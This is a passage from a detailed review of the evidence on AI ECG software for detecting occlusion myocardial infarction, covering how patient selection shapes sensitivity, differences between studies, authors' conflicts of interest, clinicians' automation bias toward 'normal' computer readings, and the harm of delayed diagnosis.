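An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of patients can produce most of this range. Suppose 1,000 people in a region have a blocked artery. In 500 of them the ST elevation is obvious, and the software flags 475. In the other 500 the signs are subtle, and it flags 200. Its sensitivity for the whole region is 67.5%.

Ambulance crews recognise 400 of the obvious cases and take them straight to the catheter laboratory. The other 600 patients go to an emergency department, where doctors activate the laboratory for the remaining 100 obvious cases and 60 of the subtle ones. Those 60 are atypical of the subtle cases because something on the tracing worried a doctor, and the same feature will often raise the software's score. Suppose the software flags 50 of them.

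| Patients in the study | Occlusions | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a blocked artery | 1,000 | 675 | 68% |
| Those with an activation | 560 | 525 | 94% |
| Those in the emergency department | 600 | 295 | 49% |

The software and its cut-off are the same in all three rows. Across the whole region, the software misses 325 occlusions, but a study of activations would count only 35 of them. The other 290 are among the 440 patients for whom nobody activated the laboratory, so an activation registry has no record of them. Adding more hospitals to the registry would not solve this problem.

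Epidemiologists use "selection effect" for the way patients get into a study and "spectrum effect" for the dependence of sensitivity on how typical the cases are. Prevalence is not part of the formula for sensitivity. Prevalence and sensitivity fall together in the first table mainly because, when doctors suspect an occlusion, more of the patients have one and more of those occlusions are easy to see.

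Selection also prevents a fair comparison with doctors, because in a study of activated patients the doctors have by definition flagged everyone. Cooper and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their data cannot be used to measure the sensitivity of routine care.

UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) describes a registry of just over 1,000 activations at three US hospitals. The software identified 553 of the confirmed STEMIs on the first ECG, compared with 427 for standard triage, and its false positive rate was about 8%, compared with nearly 42%. The higher detection count suggests that the software could have recognised some occlusions earlier. But the 42% is the share of activations that turned out not to be STEMIs, and neither method's results include occlusions that never led to an activation.

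Specificity changes in the opposite direction. The activated patients without an occlusion had worrying ECGs, so the software often flagged them too. Most Swedish patients without an occlusion had no infarction at all, and many of their tracings were presumably easy to dismiss.

Small sets of difficult ECGs show the same pattern. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the software flagged all 13 occlusions in the 33 Swiss tracings described earlier, but also 8 of the other 20 patients. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested the software on 36 selected ECGs, where it found 23 of 24 occlusions and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 12 patients. A majority vote of five emergency specialists found 16 of the 24 occlusions. Two general chatbots, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, found 13 and 14, but newer models have since replaced both.

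### Occlusions with and without ST elevation

Several studies provide patient data for checking this explanation. At Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, emergency doctors can raise an "OMI Alert" for a suspicious ECG even if it does not meet the STEMI criteria. In *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model*, Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026) could therefore compare occlusions that met the criteria with those that did not, within one hospital. They tested the software at three confidence settings. The table below uses the strictest, which counts only high-confidence flags. Also counting medium-confidence flags raised sensitivity for occlusions that did not meet the STEMI criteria from 66% to 82%, while specificity fell from 93% to 89%. For the strictest setting, the abstract gives an overall sensitivity of 90%, but the counts (115 of 142) give 81%.

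Two other studies included only patients without diagnostic ST elevation. Carvalho and colleagues studied 224 high-risk patients who had emergency angiography (abstract in Powerful Medical's *AI-Enhanced Electrocardiogram for Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, 2026). *Acute Coronary Occlusion in NSTEMI Patients* (Stathakopoulou, Varlamos and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ECGs of 42 patients in Athens with an NSTEMI and no flow in the culprit artery.

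| Share of occlusions found | ECG meets STEMI criteria | ECG does not |
|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues (counted by ECG) | 93% | 68% |
| Hellerman and colleagues | 97% (66 of 68) | 66% (49 of 74) |
| Lindow and colleagues | 93% (100 of 107) | 40% (143 of 360) |
| Nani and colleagues | – | 77% (91 of 118) |
| Carvalho and colleagues | – | 58% (75 of 129) |
| Stathakopoulou and colleagues | – | 57% (24 of 42) |

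Sensitivity was at least 93% everywhere, including Sweden, when the ECG met the STEMI criteria, but only 40% to 77% when it did not. A meta-analysis of AI readers in general, *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, also found substantially higher accuracy for STEMI than for NSTEMI.

The overall sensitivity is an average of the two columns:

overall sensitivity = s × A + (1 − s) × B

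Here s is the share of occlusions that meet the STEMI criteria, and A and B are the sensitivities for occlusions that do and do not meet them. At Stony Brook s was 48%, and in Sweden it was 23%. If the Stony Brook values of A and B had held in Sweden, the overall sensitivity there would have been 73%. The smaller share of STEMIs therefore explains about 8 of the 29 percentage points by which sensitivity differed between the two studies. The other 21 points come from occlusions without ST elevation, which the software found less often in Sweden.

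The likely reason is that the Stony Brook patients went through a second round of selection. They had no diagnostic ST elevation, but an emergency doctor had still suspected an occlusion, usually after seeing the ECG. The Swedish patients did not go through this selection, so more of their ECGs may have looked normal.

The Athens figure of 57% includes 10 of the 42 ECGs that the software categorised as "high-risk NSTEMI". Counting only the "STEMI" and "STEMI-equivalent" categories lowers it to 33% (14 ECGs). The researchers did not run the software on patients without an occlusion, so their study cannot show how many false alarms would result from including "high-risk NSTEMI".

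The software can also find more occlusions when it analyses repeated ECGs instead of a single one. In the study by Carvalho and colleagues, analysing later ECGs as well reduced the share of missed occlusions from 42% to 34%.

### Cut-offs, definitions and a poor result in Porto

The international evaluation and the Swedish study used very different cut-offs. Herman and colleagues obtained their sensitivity of 80.6% with a cut-off of 0.1106. With a cut-off of 0.5995, chosen to match the specificity of the STEMI criteria, sensitivity fell to 65.8% at a specificity of 97.5%. Comparing 65.8% with the Swedish study's 52% is fairer and roughly halves the gap in sensitivity.

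The studies also used different versions of the software. Sharkey and colleagues used eOMI v1, while the Houston and Swedish teams used its recalibrated successor, aOMI v1, so a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both. Patients in the international evaluation also had more chances to be detected, because the researchers kept the highest reading from all of a patient's ECGs before angiography.

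The software is most sensitive when the artery is still closed at angiography. In the US registry, sensitivity was 96.3% for flow grades 0 and 1, 93.1% for grade 2 and 86.9% for normal flow. In the international evaluation, counting only grades 0 and 1 as occlusions raised sensitivity from 80.6% to 87.5% but lowered specificity from 93.7% to 86.9%, because patients whose artery had partly reopened now counted as false alarms.

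The European Society of Cardiology's press release (2026) on the Bolzano study reports that software "correctly identified" 84% of cases, compared with 42% for human ECG reading. The 84% is the PPV, since 91 of the 108 flagged patients had an occlusion. The 42% matches the share of angiograms that revealed an occlusion (118 of 283), and doctors chose patients for angiography using troponin as well as the ECG. Neither figure is a sensitivity, so the study doesn't cleanly compare the software with a person reading the same ECG.

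In a study from Porto, *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction*, Alves, Viana and colleagues (2026) analysed 812 patients with a confirmed infarction, 84% of whom had an occlusion. The model's sensitivity was only 58.9%, compared with 54.2% for the STEMI criteria and 59.8% for experienced cardiologists. Its specificity was 85.7%. Neither patient selection nor ST elevation explains the low sensitivity.

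More than half of these occlusions met the STEMI criteria. With the values of A and B from the international evaluation, the software should have found about 81% of them. The cardiologists did no better than the software, so the shortfall may be due to the tracings or to how the hospital defined an occlusion. Alves and colleagues suggest that differences in patients, workflow and ECG recording may explain it, and recommend local calibration before hospitals use the software.

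### Activations that doctors cancelled

Cardiologists sometimes cancel an emergency doctor's activation of the catheterisation laboratory. Sharkey and colleagues excluded these cases, but Friedman and colleagues studied them, and their abstract appears in Powerful Medical's *Can an AI ECG algorithm improve diagnostic accuracy for acute coronary occlusion* (2026). Of 1,224 activations at three US centres, doctors had cancelled 185 because the ECG did not meet the STEMI criteria, and 17 of those patients had an occlusion.

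The software flagged 16 of the 17 ECGs, a sensitivity of 94%, with a specificity of 73%. It would also have raised about 45 false alarms. On review, 8 of the 17 ECGs did meet the STEMI criteria, so some of the cancellations came from misapplying those criteria.

These numbers are promising for a second opinion when two doctors disagree. But with only 17 cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 71%. An emergency doctor had also found all of these ECGs alarming, so the patients resemble those in the activation studies more than they resemble the 224 whom the software missed in Sweden. And because an occlusion had to appear on an angiogram, a patient whose activation was cancelled and who never had an angiogram could not count as a miss.

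Using the software to call off activations risks delaying treatment for patients who have an occlusion. Powerful Medical's *Independent retrospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-guided pathway* (2026) compared standard care with a hypothetical pathway that included Queen of Hearts, using 495 activations at UC Davis Medical Center. With the hypothetical pathway, specificity rose from 60.9% to 76.2%, but sensitivity fell from 98.1% to 95.4%. The pathway would have deferred 43 of 347 emergency angiograms, and 7 of those 43 patients had an occlusion.

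### Results by artery and with an abnormal QRS complex

Most of these studies group their results by artery rather than by heart wall. In the US registry, sensitivity was 96% for the right coronary artery, 94% for the left anterior descending and 92% for the circumflex. Herman and colleagues found no significant difference between arteries.

Such small differences are surprising because the standard leads cover the circumflex territory poorly. Selection probably explains part of this, since the 92% describes circumflex infarctions that someone had already noticed. The circumflex was the culprit in 12.5% of the infarctions with a culprit artery in the US registry and in 7.5% of the confirmed occlusions in Houston, but in 49% of the blocked arteries that Stathakopoulou and colleagues found among NSTEMI patients.

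The Stony Brook results suggest a larger gap. Hellerman and colleagues list seven missed arteries, which fits the software's most permissive setting. Three of the seven were circumflex arteries, although the circumflex accounted for only 11% of all occlusions. None was a right coronary artery, which accounted for 33%. However, the software can detect some occlusions in the circumflex territory that people miss. In one of the Swiss patients, it flagged a blocked marginal branch that all three cardiologists had missed.

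The evidence on ECGs with an abnormal QRS complex is more consistent. Sensitivity was 57% (20 of 35) for patients with left bundle branch block in the US registry and 58% for ECGs with a wide QRS complex in the international evaluation. In Houston, the software correctly dismissed all seven false activations with left bundle branch block, all three with pacing, and 15 of 17 with a thickened ventricle. A detector that seldom flags such ECGs would produce few false alarms and many misses, but the numbers are too small to be sure that this is the explanation.

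In the registry, the software did not flag 128 ECGs from patients with a culprit artery. Sharkey, an experienced cardiologist, re-read them and judged that 81 had a pattern that justified an emergency angiogram. In 57 of these 81, the pattern was ST elevation.

### Detectors from Pittsburgh and Lund

Al-Zaiti and colleagues trained a detector on angiograms before Queen of Hearts. Their ECG-SMART model, published in 2023, weighs 73 measurements of the waveform. They used ambulance ECGs from 4,026 patients with chest pain. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, the model's AUROC for occlusion was 0.91 on patients held back from training, compared with 0.79 for clinicians and 0.78 for commercial software. At two other sites, with 3,287 patients, the model's AUROC fell to 0.87, compared with 0.80 for clinicians and 0.75 for the commercial software.

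Later developers stopped choosing measurements and trained networks on the waveform itself. Hellerman and colleagues note that the 2023 model needed a particular ECG file format, whereas Queen of Hearts accepts a photograph. Lindow and colleagues call for a comparison of the two on the same patients, because their AUROCs come from different populations and so don't show which is better.

In *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues in Lund (2026) trained another detector on half of the same Swedish patients and tested it on a quarter. Using the ECG and medical history, it found 44% of occlusions at a specificity of 98%. Adding the first troponin result raised detection to 64% at almost the same specificity.

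This detector had only about 230 occlusions to learn from, so its 44% is not the most an ECG reader can achieve, and Queen of Hearts did better. But two separately developed networks both missed around half of the occlusions in this population, and adding a troponin blood test caught a good part of those missed. This suggests many of the missed occlusions showed little on the first ECG. The drawback is that the troponin result takes up to 45 minutes.

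### The doubled sensitivity and the shareholders

Supporters of the software stress that it more than doubled the sensitivity of the STEMI criteria in Sweden, with fewer than half the false alarms. This is stronger evidence than any single sensitivity figure, because both methods were tested on the same tracings with the same definition of an occlusion. However, the gain in sensitivity varied widely, from 48 percentage points in the international evaluation to 29 in Sweden, 21 in Houston and 5 in Porto. The software was also compared only with the STEMI criteria, and doctors use more than those criteria.

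Three people with ties to Powerful Medical helped to write the international evaluation, the US registry study and the Swedish study. Robert Herman is a co-founder and the chief medical officer of the company. Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, two leading advocates of classifying infarctions by occlusion, have shares or stock options in it, and they also co-wrote the study of cancelled activations. Powerful Medical describes the UC Davis pathway study as independent, with investigators who had no financial interest in the developer, but lists Herman as one of its authors.

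Smith and Meyers helped label the ECGs used to train the network, and they were also the two "ECG experts" with whom the developers compared it in the international evaluation. The experts' sensitivity was 73.0%, and the network's was 80.6%.

Authors' shareholdings do not explain the range of results. The lowest sensitivity in the first table comes from a study with three shareholders among its authors, while the Swiss team, with no author from the company, reported 100%. The Swedish study also had safeguards, since the company neither paid for it nor helped classify the occlusions. Financial interests could still influence which comparisons researchers choose and which results they emphasise. The studies from Porto and Athens, with no company authors, reported some of the weakest results.

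A more basic limitation is that nearly all of these studies are retrospective. Researchers ran the software on stored ECGs, so its output did not affect treatment. Even in the prospective Bolzano study, the software ran alongside normal care. The DIFOCCULT-3 trial in Turkey is meant to fill this gap. According to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, it randomises 6,000 patients at 18 sites to test ECG reading assisted by Queen of Hearts, and its main outcome combines death and readmission within a year.

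## What clinicians do when the software reports nothing wrong

An infarction that the software misses goes unrecognised only if the people who see the printout miss it too. Nearly all the research on how clinicians respond to the software concerns rule-based programs.

### From the recording to the waiting room

The American Heart Association recommends that patients with chest pain have an ECG within ten minutes of arrival and that a clinician check it immediately for STEMI. *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at a large Massachusetts hospital. A technician or triage nurse records the ECG on a machine running the 12SL program and immediately shows it to an emergency physician, who has to interrupt other work. The physician glances at the tracing and the program's statement, then decides whether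 the patient needs urgent treatment or can wait. The sheet goes into the chart, where the doctor who later sees the patient will find the same statement.

A printout can leave out an infarction in several ways. "Normal ECG" applies to the whole tracing, while "nonspecific ST-T wave abnormality" means that something is unusual without specifying what. The program may also list other findings, such as right bundle branch block, without mentioning infarction. The doctor then can't tell whether the program found no sign of infarction or couldn't assess it because the block distorts the ST segment. A neural network may also leave out the infarction label because its score was just below the threshold. Queen of Hearts prints "Not OMI" with a confidence level, but this result applies only to occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), and the rest of the tracing may still be abnormal.

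Most infarctions the software misses are probably not labelled "normal". Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”*, cite a very large study in which 7.9% of patients with an acute infarction had a normal ECG and 35% had a nonspecific one. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test on ambulance ECGs in which a program recognised 58 of 100 STEMIs. The most common statements on the other 42 were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". Most of the debate has still been about ECGs labelled "normal", because some emergency physicians want to stop reviewing them at triage.

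### The dispute over "normal" triage ECGs

Constant interruptions to read ECGs can cause mistakes in the care of other patients. In Massachusetts, the program labelled about 40% of triage ECGs "normal" or "otherwise normal" (for example, normal apart from a slow heart rate), so letting those ECGs wait would remove a large share of the interruptions.

Deutsch and colleagues concluded that these ECGs could safely wait until a doctor saw the patient. Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (*Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, 2017) and Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (*Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*, 2024) also found the label reassuring. A pilot study from Derby, England (Tabner, Jones and colleagues, *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal*, 2021) reached the opposite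 conclusion.

| Study | ECGs labelled normal | Who checked them | Cases that needed different or faster care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 (of 855 triage ECGs) | A cardiologist, then two emergency physicians for the 13 disputed ECGs | 1, according to one of the two physicians |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | The emergency physician at the time, and a cardiologist later | 3 |
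| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | A cardiologist, plus the final diagnosis | 0 |
| Tabner and colleagues | 40, from patients without chest pain | Two emergency physicians | 19 according to at least one, 5 according to both |

The Derby result reflects disagreement between doctors more than errors by the software. The two physicians agreed little better than chance, and the changes they asked for included looking up an old ECG.

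The Massachusetts study is the largest, with 2,275 patients. None had a final diagnosis of STEMI or any other acute coronary syndrome, and 98.6% went home. Finding no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6 per 1,000 (Deutsch and colleagues give a more cautious limit of 4 per 1,000). But half the patients were 47 or younger, and 42% had come for something other than chest pain. The researchers did not follow anyone after the visit, so they would not have counted an occlusion in a patient sent home. They note that the study does not directly address occlusions without ST elevation.

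Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues found two patients who needed emergency referral to the catheter laboratory and one who needed to go straight to the resuscitation area. They checked patients' outcomes only when a doctor had disagreed with the machine, so they could not have counted an occlusion that every reader missed.

Whether the software has missed an infarction also depends on the reference standard. *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG. Wait for troponin?* (McLaren, 2025) describes a 68-year-old woman whose final diagnosis was STEMI. The emergency physician had noticed ST elevation in the inferior and lateral leads, but staff called in the catheter team only when her troponin came back positive. A cardiologist who read the first ECG without knowing the outcome called it normal. The program's reading therefore matched the cardiologist's but not the final diagnosis, and the same circularity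 affects training labels.

In both of these larger studies, emergency physicians saw the ECGs as soon as staff recorded them. The studies therefore measured how often the label was wrong, but not what happens to patients when a physician reads the ECG later.

### Why the Toronto result doesn't contradict the triage studies

McLaren, an emergency physician in Toronto, started instead with patients who had needed emergency treatment, working with Stephen Smith and other colleagues. Kusterbeck reports in *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* that they reviewed 536 activations that led to angiography at two emergency departments between 2016 and 2022. In 394 of these patients, a culprit artery needed treatment. The program had labelled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 16 of the 394 (4.1%).

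The triage studies estimate what share of "normal" ECGs come from patients with an urgent problem, while the Toronto review estimates what share of patients with a blocked artery get a "normal" label. Suppose a department records 10,000 triage ECGs and 100 of the patients (1%) have an occlusion. Suppose also that the program labels 4,000 of the ECGs normal (40%, as in Massachusetts), including 4 of the 100 occlusions (4%, as in Toronto).

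| | Labelled normal | Not labelled normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| No occlusion | 3,996 | 5,904 | 9,900 |

Only one in 1,000 of these ECGs comes from a patient with an occlusion, so the NPV of the "normal" label is 99.9%. At that rate, Hughes and colleagues would expect to find 0.2 cases, Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues about one, and Deutsch and colleagues about two. The chance of finding none in the Massachusetts sample would be about 10%, so its result is not surprising. The Toronto count is also only about one patient per department per year, and Hughes and colleagues collected ECGs for only 16 weeks.

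The 4% may be too low. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog (2024) points out that the review left out patients admitted with an NSTEMI and treated later, whose signs are most likely to be subtle. But the triage studies limit how much higher the figure can be. If 1% of patients had an occlusion and the program labelled 10% of occlusions normal, Deutsch and colleagues should have found five or six such cases. The chance of finding none, as they did, would be about 0.3%. Either the program labels fewer than 10% of occlusions normal, or fewer than 1% of their patients had an occlusion, or some patients with occlusions went home undiagnosed.

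Karim and colleagues tested whether software could detect occlusions on ECGs that a conventional program had labelled normal. They ran Queen of Hearts on all the ECGs from 42 patients who had a confirmed occlusion and at least one such tracing. It flagged 41 of the 57 tracings labelled normal (72%), including 29 of the 37 that were a patient's first ECG (78%). Slight ST elevation and reciprocal changes were each present in 46 of the 57, and four even met the STEMI criteria.

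These results prove that a "normal" tracing can contain visible signs of an occlusion, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Karim and colleagues included only patients in whom Smith had recognised the occlusion on a "normal" ECG, mostly from his blog. This excluded tracings without a visible sign, so 78% is probably higher than the software would achieve on all occlusions labelled "normal". Every patient had an occlusion, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. Smith, Meyers and Herman, whose financial ties to the software's maker were described earlier, co-wrote the study.

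### How a wrong printout influences the reader

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The 2025 editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* distinguishes this from automation complacency, in which people trust a system so much that they become less vigilant. Complacency seems the greater danger with a "normal" label, because the label gives the doctor no finding to check.

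*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports the most detailed experiment on ECGs. Thirty junior doctors in the Czech Republic, half of them training in cardiology, read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round they had no computer diagnosis. In another they had a single diagnosis for each ECG, half of them deliberately wrong. In the last round they chose from four diagnoses for each ECG, one of which was correct.

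When the computer's single diagnosis was correct, the cardiology trainees agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%. When it was wrong, the cardiology trainees still agreed 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%. The next table gives odds ratios for a correct reading, relative to readings made with a wrong computer diagnosis and adjusted for the doctors' specialty, experience and confidence. The last column converts these ratios into accuracy for a hypothetical reader who is right half the time when the computer is wrong.

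| What the doctor saw | Odds ratio for a correct reading | Accuracy of the imaginary reader |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong diagnosis | 1 | 50% |
| No diagnosis | 1.40 | 58% |
| Four diagnoses, one correct | 4.43 | 82% |
| One correct diagnosis | 10.87 | 92% |

A correct printout helped doctors a great deal, but a wrong one made them do worse than they did with no printout. The good result with four diagnoses may not carry over to practice, because the correct answer was always among them and the doctors had already seen the ECGs twice. In ordinary use, computer diagnoses are wrong much less than half the time, which could make doctors trust them more than they did in the experiment. Only ten of the 100 ECGs showed an acute coronary syndrome, too few to analyse separately, so the experiment can't show how often a "normal" label would lead doctors to miss an infarction.

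A printout can also change what doctors do without changing how they read the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 trainee doctors a short case history and an ECG, some with a false computer report of acute ischaemia. The false report did not significantly change how the trainees interpreted the tracing, but 30% of those who received it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the rest. If the effect also works in the other direction, a doctor who notices a slightly raised ST segment might do less about it because the printout reads "normal". The experiment used a single ECG and did not test this.

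Removing the statements would probably do more harm than good. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, asked 892 doctors, nurses, students and other health workers to read 30 ECGs, first without the computer's report and then with it. Accuracy improved by 15.1%, and each reading took 52 seconds less. Some of this improvement may come from practice, since everyone saw the same ECGs twice. The improvement is also an average over all the reports, which can hide the effect of the wrong ones.

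Evidence on how clinicians respond to advice from newer AI systems comes mostly from other fields. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. For ECGs, the DIFOCCULT-3 trial of Queen of Hearts should provide more direct evidence.

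### How many misses a clinician catches

The usual safeguard against a missing label is that a doctor also reads the ECG. If doctors never overrule a correct alarm, the sensitivity of the two together is

combined sensitivity = S + (1 − S) × C

where S is the software's sensitivity and C is the share of its misses that the doctor catches. Suppose the software and the doctor would each find 60 of 100 occlusions when working alone. If their errors were unrelated, the doctor would catch 60% of the software's 40 misses, and the combined sensitivity would be 84%.

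*Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG* (McLaren, 2023) reports that emergency physicians in Toronto recognised the occlusion in real time in only 6 of the 16 patients (37.5%) whose ECG was labelled "normal". With C at 37.5%, the combined sensitivity in the example falls to 75%, and 25 patients are missed instead of 16. The true share may be lower still, because the review left out patients whose occlusion nobody recognised in time for an emergency activation. The six patients reached the catheter laboratory after 80 minutes on average, and the other ten after 238. The six probably had ECGs that were easier to read, so the "normal" label can't account for the whole difference.

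Doctors and software tend to miss the same infarctions because the signs are faint and both are trained to look for ST elevation. McLaren shows the ECGs of four of the 16 patients. In two of the four, the cardiologists who later gave the official reading called the first ECG normal or "otherwise normal". Queen of Hearts also missed the problem on both ECGs, but the emergency physician had recognised it in one patient, who had a nearly blocked branch of the circumflex artery.

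Routine hospital records also suggest that doctors are better at removing false alarms than at adding missed findings. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the 12SL program's reports with the final versions for 159,630 ECGs at a Los Angeles hospital. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. They deleted terms related to ischaemia or infarction from 7,290 reports but made only 869 additions of such terms, about one for every 180 ECGs in the study. The program may use these terms too freely and seldom omit them when they apply, so the difference doesn't prove that physicians overlooked infarctions. The study had no data on patient outcomes that could settle this.

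Doctors can miss a software error even when the printout names a specific diagnosis. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that in Swedish primary care, software wrongly diagnosed one of these rhythm disorders in 89 patients, and the physician left the error uncorrected in 36 (40%). Those doctors had a diagnosis to check against the tracing, but when the software wrongly prints "normal", the doctor has to find the abnormality without a prompt.

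Reviewing every "normal" ECG would therefore catch only some of the missed occlusions. In the department with 10,000 triage ECGs, doctors would have to review 4,000 "normal" tracings that include four occlusions, and at the Toronto rate they would recognise one or two. Ken Grauer, an editor of Smith's blog, estimates in a comment on McLaren's article that a trained reader needs less than five seconds to spot most of these subtle occlusions. At five seconds each, the 4,000 tracings would take about five and a half hours to read, although each interruption takes longer than the reading itself.

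## What a missed occlusion costs the patient

While a coronary artery stays blocked, the muscle beyond it keeps dying. Scar tissue gradually replaces the dead muscle, and scar doesn't contract. A patient who loses a small part of the left ventricle may feel well afterwards, but a larger loss can leave the heart too weak to pump enough blood (heart failure). After a very large loss, blood pressure can collapse (cardiogenic shock), and many patients die. Even when the infarct is small, injured muscle can also set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the circulation within seconds.

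How much harm a missed ECG finding causes depends on where the patient goes next. Some patients go home with an undiagnosed infarction. Others are admitted because their troponin is raised, are diagnosed with NSTEMI and wait many hours for an angiogram while the artery is still closed. Admitted patients at least have a heart monitor, a defibrillator nearby and anti-clotting drugs, which patients sent home lack.

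### Patients sent home with an infarction

The classic estimate comes from *Missed Diagnoses of Acute Cardiac Ischemia in the Emergency Department* (Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2000), which followed 10,689 patients with chest pain or similar symptoms at ten US hospitals in 1993. Doctors sent home 19 (2.1%) of the 889 who had an infarction. After adjustment for other risks, these patients died 1.9 times as often as those admitted. However, the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 5.2, so 19 patients are too few to show that being sent home raised the risk. Among all patients with a poor blood supply to the heart, the odds of being sent home were about three times as high if the ECG was normal or inconclusive.

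Doctors in 1993 relied on older blood tests, which detected fewer infarctions than today's high-sensitivity troponin tests. Anand, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin on Presentation to Rule Out Myocardial Infarction*, studied 31,492 Scottish patients whose first troponin was not raised. With a pathway that sent patients home early if their troponin was very low, 56 of 16,792 (0.3%) had an infarction or died of heart disease within 30 days of discharge, compared with 57 of 14,700 (0.4%) with the older, slower pathway.

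The American 2.1% is a share of infarctions. As a share of everyone tested, which is how the Scottish 0.3% is expressed, it would be 19 of 10,689, or 0.2%. The higher Scottish figure doesn't mean that care has become worse, because it includes infarctions that began after the patient had left hospital, and newer tests also detect smaller infarctions.

Troponin catches many infarctions that an ECG reader misses, but it is a poor guide to whether the artery is blocked. In the Massachusetts patients with suspected heart attacks and no ST elevation, Kadir and colleagues found that the first troponin hardly separated those with an occlusion from the rest (AUROC 0.56). The AUROC at six hours was only 0.65. A troponin test can therefore keep a patient with a missed occlusion in hospital without showing that the case is urgent.

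### Occlusions treated as NSTEMI

*Impact of total occlusion of culprit artery in acute non-ST elevation myocardial infarction* (Khan, Golwala and colleagues, 2017) combined seven studies with 40,777 NSTEMI patients. The culprit artery was completely blocked at angiography in 25.5% of them. In the short term, these patients were 1.67 times as likely to die as those whose artery was open (95% interval 1.31 to 2.13), and over longer follow-up they were 1.42 times as likely (1.08 to 1.86). Later papers tend to round this up. For example, *From STEMI to occlusion MI* describes the mortality as nearly double.

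The meta-analysis compared patients with blocked and open arteries, not patients treated early and late, so it can't show how many deaths the delay caused. A complete blockage usually threatens more muscle than a partial one, so some of the extra deaths would probably have happened even if doctors had treated every patient immediately.

Kadir and colleagues found no excess of deaths among patients with an occlusion. In hospital, 3 of 98 patients with an occlusion died, compared with 10 of 383 without one. After two years, the death rates were 4.7% with an occlusion and 10.0% without, and after five years they were 10.5% and 20.0%. The five-year difference was of borderline statistical significance and depended on how the researchers counted a single death.

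The patients with an occlusion were younger (a median age of 65.5 against 70) and about half as likely to have heart failure, and the researchers did not adjust the death rates for these differences. They also included only patients who had an angiogram and a usable set of troponin results, which excluded anyone who died while waiting for the catheter laboratory. Khan and colleagues' patients with an occlusion were also younger and healthier, according to Kadir and colleagues, yet they died more often. The meta-analysis is the better guide to mortality because it is larger, but its pattern may not appear in every small group of patients.

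### Median waits of 2.8 and 19 hours

The clearest evidence of how long these patients wait comes from a Swedish emergency department study, in which Lindow and colleagues measured the time from the first ECG to angiography in the patients with an occlusion who had an angiogram. The range in brackets covers the middle half of these patients.

| Patients with an occlusion | Median time to angiography | Angiography within 90 minutes |
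|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Queen of Hearts | 2.8 hours (2.1–4.9) | 21 (9.9%) |
| Not flagged by Queen of Hearts | 19 hours (7–33) | 3 (1.6%) |
| Met the STEMI criteria | 2.3 hours (1.8–3.1) | 11 (12%) |
| Did not meet the STEMI criteria | 13 hours (3.9–28) | 14 (4.2%) |

The software did not cause the 16-hour difference between the first two rows, because the researchers ran it on stored ECGs and no doctor who treated these patients saw its output. Lindow and colleagues suggest that doctors recognised signs of ischaemia on the same tracings, or that the patients with the shorter delay were more obviously ill.

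Results for the other readers in the study support this explanation. Patients with an occlusion waited a median of 2.7 hours if the Glasgow program's statement suggested an infarction and 14 hours if it did not, although the program found far fewer occlusions. Any reader that detects the more obvious cases will show such a gap, because doctors treat those sooner anyway.

The software could not have shortened the longest waits, because it did not flag those patients. In Sweden, it could have helped only the 243 patients it did flag. Their waits could have been shorter, since only 21 had angiography within 90 minutes and a quarter of those with an angiogram waited almost five hours or more.

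Herman and colleagues' international evaluation includes a similar estimate. According to Tomala and Kłaczyński, the STEMI criteria missed an occlusion in 330 patients, and 218 of them waited more than two hours for doctors to reopen the artery. The software flagged 133 of those 218 on the first ECG. If doctors had acted on its output, the mean time to diagnosis would have fallen from 5.3 hours to 2.3 hours. This is presumably the source of the manufacturer's claim that the software detects heart attacks up to three hours earlier. However, as *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* points out, the study did not test whether the software speeds up treatment or improves outcomes, so the reduction is hypothetical.

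### Does a longer wait mean a larger infarct?

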